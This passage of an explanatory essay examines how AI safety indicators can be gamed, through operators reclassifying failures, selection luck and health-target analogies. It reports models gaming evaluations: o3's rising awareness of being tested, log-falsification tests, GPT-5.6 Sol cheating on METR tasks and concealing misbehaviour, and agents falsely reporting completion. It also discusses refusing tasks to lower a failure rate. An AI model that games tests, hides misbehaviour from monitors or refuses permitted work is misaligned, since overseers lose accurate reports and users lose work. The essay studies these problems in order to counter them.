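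*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 candidates on a public leaderboard before it released Llama 4. The leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, ranks models by people's votes between two anonymous answers. It let some companies test variants privately and publish only the score they preferred. To see how much scores could differ by chance, the researchers entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap is unsurprising. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The test with identical copies is still convincing, although a single pair can't show how much companies usually gain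 by choosing their best score.

An operator can correct for this kind of luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as the form that seems easiest to beat, using Bayesian statistics. Suppose earlier releases suggest that candidates' true rates vary around 20 with a variance of 4 (a standard deviation of 2), and sampling error adds a variance of 20. Then only 4 ÷ (4 + 20), or one-sixth, of any gap between a measured rate and 20 is likely to be real, so a measured rate of 15 implies a true rate of about 19. The operator can also measure the chosen release again on 100,000 fresh trajectories, which gives a result that isn't biased by the selection.

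This correction assumes that extreme errors are rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak Goodhart effect when errors follow a normal distribution. When extreme errors are common enough, though, the measure and the goal can become negatively correlated among the best scores. A logging fault could cause such an error. If the grader can't read one candidate's records, that candidate might show 1 failure while the others show about 20, and the operator would choose it because of the broken measurement. An unusually good result is therefore a reason to check the logs and the grader.

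### What an organisation can do to the number

An organisation can lower its reported rate without making any task safer, often without meaning to. In a hypothetical month, the coding agent handles 1,000,000 tasks and has 250 serious failures. The grader catches 80% of them, people confirm those 200, and the operator reports a rate of 20 per 100,000 tasks without correcting for the 50 failures the grader missed. Each row of the table changes one part of this example.

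| Change | Reported rate per 100,000 | Real serious failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 250 |
| Reclassify 80 of the 200 confirmed failures as minor | 12 | 250 |
| Add 1,000,000 simple look-up tasks that never fail | 10 | 250 |
| Stop monitoring the longest 5% of tasks, which contain 40% of the failures | 12.6 | 250 |
| Switch to a grader with a recall of 50% | 12.5 | 250 |
| Refuse 200,000 tasks that would have produced half the failures | 12.5 | 125 |

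If the first four changes happened together and each had a proportional effect, the operator would report a rate of about 2.4 per 100,000 even though there were still 250 failures a month. Each change could have an innocent explanation. A popular new feature may bring in the easy tasks, long trajectories may be too long for the grader to read, and the new grader may be cheaper.

Unlike the other changes, refusals prevent real failures. But they leave 200,000 tasks undone, and developers may give those tasks to a less safe tool whose failures this operator doesn't count.

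Several of these changes have been documented in health services, because governments have tied money, jobs and reputations to their indicators. In England, the government wanted ambulances to reach 75% of calls about possibly life-threatening emergencies within 8 minutes. From 2002, it gave every ambulance trust (the public body that runs a local service) a star rating that depended heavily on this target, and chief executives of trusts with no stars risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, report that the number of trusts meeting the target rose from 3 in 2000–01 to 26 out of 31 in 2004–05.

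The ratings had no 8-minute target for less urgent calls. At both the start and the end of the period, only one trust reached 75% of those calls within 8 minutes. The worst trust's share fell from 35% to 27%. Shifting effort towards the most urgent patients may have been the right choice, but someone who saw only the targeted figure would have thought the whole service had greatly improved.

Some of the reported improvement was also false. Six of the 31 trusts misrecorded response times, some by changing a call's urgency after the event. An operator who downgrades failures from serious to minor after reading them changes the indicator in the same way.

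Bevan and Hamblin describe other cases that resemble rows in the table. Scotland's published waiting-time statistics left out many patients who were waiting for treatment. New York State began publishing death rates after heart bypass surgery for each hospital and surgeon, and by 1992 it had the lowest rate in the country, adjusted for how ill the patients were. But other researchers concluded that such reporting gives surgeons and hospitals an incentive to turn away the most difficult patients, much as an agent might refuse risky tasks.

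A loosely defined indicator lets organisations choose whom to count. *Examining organisational responses to performance-based financial incentive systems* reports that, for staff flu vaccination in England's health service, the data collection instructions allowed a hospital to include trainee nurses among the vaccinated staff but leave them out of the total, which would raise its reported vaccination rate. The study says the possibility of manipulation can't be ignored, but it does not prove that manipulation explains its results.

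An operator can change a grader without misleading anyone if it recalculates the old figures. OpenAI changed its graders after it first reported GPT-5's scores on the Challenging Prompts, so Williams and colleagues used recomputed scores to compare GPT-5 with later models.

### What a model can do to the number

Training can lower the measured failure rate more than the real one, even if the model never tries to deceive anyone. In the month described above, the grader caught 200 failures and missed 50. If developers train the next version on those 200 and eliminate nine-tenths of such failures, while the kinds that the grader misses continue as before, caught failures would fall from 200 to 20, but total failures would fall only from 250 to 70.

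| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Failures the grader catches | 200 | 20 |
| Failures the grader misses | 50 | 50 |
| Reported rate per 100,000 | 20 | 2 |
| Real failures | 250 | 70 |
| Grader's recall | 80% | 29% |

Real failures have fallen by a factor of 3.6, while the indicator has fallen by a factor of ten. An operator who assumed that the grader still had a recall of 80% would estimate 25 real failures, when there are 70. The grader's recall has fallen because training removed the failures it was good at finding. Training a model against a monitor can also make the model's misbehaviour harder to detect.

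A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that, as OpenAI trained its reasoning model o3, the share of alignment tests in which the model's reasoning mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. This happened during capabilities training, before safety training began. The training tasks included no alignment tests, so the increase was unintended. The researchers also found that this kind of reasoning affected how often the finished model misbehaved.

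In a test that pressures the model to falsify a log, the misbehaviour rate fell from 95.2% late in capabilities training to 0.7% in the released model. Over the same period, the share of runs in which the model reasoned about graders or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for the right reasons, or learned not to put such reasoning into words. An indicator based on this test would show an excellent result in either case, and the researchers are still working on ways to distinguish the two.

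Graders also have to decide how to score a model that gets its result by breaking the test's rules. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A 50% time horizon of ten hours means the model succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person about ten hours, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains. It doesn't measure how long the model itself works.

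METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores the cheating attempts.

| How cheating attempts count | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
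| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so it was not a neutral choice. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It instead used other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond its competitors. It also notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

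The time horizon measures capability, but a safety indicator needs a similar scoring rule. If the coding agent passes a safety check by tampering with it, the operator could count the run as safe, discard it or count it as a failure. Only counting it as a failure stops tampering from improving the score. The problem extends beyond METR's tests, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July seem to have been interested in how their own test's scorer worked.

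METR found the visible faults of GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat reassuring. The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI detected and reported it, which suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If future models showed far fewer faults, METR could become more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. A falling indicator is therefore hard to interpret on its own, and the operator needs separate evidence that the monitor still works, such as its recall on known failures from the new version.

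### Remedies and what they cost

Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, regards some distortion as unavoidable, so a remedy can only limit it.

The cheapest first step is to fix the definitions before measuring anything: what counts as a failure, the severity tiers, the denominator, and the grader's model and instructions. This prevents most of the changes in the first table, or at least makes them visible. But a frozen indicator doesn't count new kinds of failure or use better graders. When the operator updates the definitions, it can report the old and new versions side by side for a few months, at roughly twice the grading cost.

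Fixed rules also give people time to learn how to exploit them. The flu vaccination study cites Bevan and Hood's earlier advice not to specify far in advance how performance will be measured, because doing so almost invites gaming. That advice conflicts with freezing definitions. One compromise is to publish the definitions but keep secret which trajectories the auditors will read.

Publishing a forecast before release can reveal that a candidate was chosen because of a lucky score. If the operator picks the best of five candidates and forecasts 15 failures per 100,000, the rate in production will be about 20, and outsiders can see the gap. A company can still mislead them by making several forecasts and publishing only the one that came true. Singh and colleagues similarly propose that Chatbot Arena publish every score permanently and limit how many variants a company can test privately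 at once, for instance to three.

OpenAI's registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 show that an early record is useful because it lets readers trace each amendment and correction. The company has to accept that some of its forecasts will be publicly wrong. Even an accurate forecast doesn't show that the grader is right.

Developers who keep a grader out of training have one measurement they haven't optimised against. A separate grader with different blind spots might find some of the 50 failures that the first one missed. METR similarly credits OpenAI with not training against its models' chain of thought (their written reasoning), which reduces the pressure on a model to hide its intentions.

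If developers hold out some known failures for measurement, they can't train on all of them. OpenAI turned the misbehaviour of its long-running model into new tests, and found that improving on those tests also led to safer behaviour in production. Deliberately optimising for a measure can therefore make a model safer. But OpenAI also warns, in its research on evaluation awareness, that developers who keep turning the misbehaviour they catch into tests and optimising against them may favour models that behave well only when monitored. The coding agent's operator could train on half of its known failures and keep the other half for measurement. Even the held-out half becomes less useful each time the operator uses it to choose between candidates, because the choice favours candidates that scored well by chance.

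An agent that refuses every task has a perfect safety record, so a safety indicator needs a usefulness indicator beside it. The operator could report the share of requests that the agent completes and how often it interrupts the user. In the earlier example, the safety rate would improve by more than a third, while the usefulness indicator would show 200,000 refused tasks. Operators need both measures to adjust safeguards. OpenAI, for example, made the first safeguards for its long-running model deliberately conservative, then adjusted them to reduce unnecessary interruptions while trying not to weaken protection.

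The pair doesn't settle how many refused tasks are worth one prevented failure. Commercial pressure may also push the operator to favour usefulness. The agent may raise the completion rate by falsely reporting that it has finished a task, so someone has to check those reports too.

Random human audits can catch several kinds of manipulation because the auditors read cases classified as harmless, minor or outside the indicator's scope. Suppose the operator has moved 80 serious failures into the minor tier, which now holds 800 tasks. An auditor who rereads 100 of those tasks at random should find about 10 of the misclassified failures, and will almost certainly find at least one. Finding missed failures in ordinary traffic is much harder. If there are 50 in 1,000,000 tasks, a random sample of 10,000 would include at least one only about 40% of the time.

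Audits also need people who are independent of the team being judged. In *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target*, Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019) studied gaming at four sites under a target that 95% of emergency patients be admitted, discharged or transferred within six hours. In *Games People Play*, Lines (2020) says their work raises the question of whether anyone can trust performance figures without independent verification.

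Outside evaluators can supply some of that independence. To evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received access to the model's raw reasoning and information about incidents inside OpenAI. In return, it signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR says it understood the review to cover confidential information and did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. But OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk based on non-public information, and METR asks readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

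METR says a conventional test before release can't establish whether models are merely getting better at evading a company's monitoring. Finding out would require deep access to the company's internal systems. An auditor of the coding agent would similarly need production trajectories, grader instructions and past severity decisions, and these records may contain customers' private code.

### Why an imperfect indicator can still be worth having

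The ambulance figures are a good argument for having an indicator despite these distortions. Wales introduced the same 8-minute target in 1999 but did not include it in a public ranking. When the Welsh service missed the target, the government lowered it to 65% in 2004 and 60% in 2005. England was the only part of the United Kingdom to meet the original target in the period that Bevan and Hamblin studied. Even without counting the six trusts that misrecorded times, at least 20 met it in 2004–05, compared with 3 four years earlier, provided that their records were sound.

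Bevan and Hamblin argue that people are unlikely to take a measurement system seriously enough to improve if it gives them no reason to game it. They therefore want protections against gaming built in from the start. The comparison can't show how much of England's improvement came from reputational pressure and how much from the threat to chief executives' jobs, a limit they acknowledge for the star ratings in general.

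Hamblin was more sceptical in a later paper with Shuker, *Beyond Targets* (2020), which argues that tight measurement has failed to restore trust in health professionals and may have damaged it further. Hamblin and Shuker prefer measures that patients, local services and central agencies agree on together. The coding agent's operator could similarly let each customer help define unsafe behaviour, since a bank and a games studio worry about different failures. The definitions would fit each customer's work better, but rates would be harder to compare between customers.

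Whether a biased indicator is better than none also depends on what it replaces. If release decisions would otherwise rest on scattered complaints and the product team's confidence, even a biased rate gives outsiders a definition and a denominator to challenge. But the indicator can do harm if the operator reads fewer trajectories because the rate looks low. In one batch, the food-ordering agent's release gate caught none of the defects that reviewers found, so a company that had replaced those reviewers with the gate would have missed them all.
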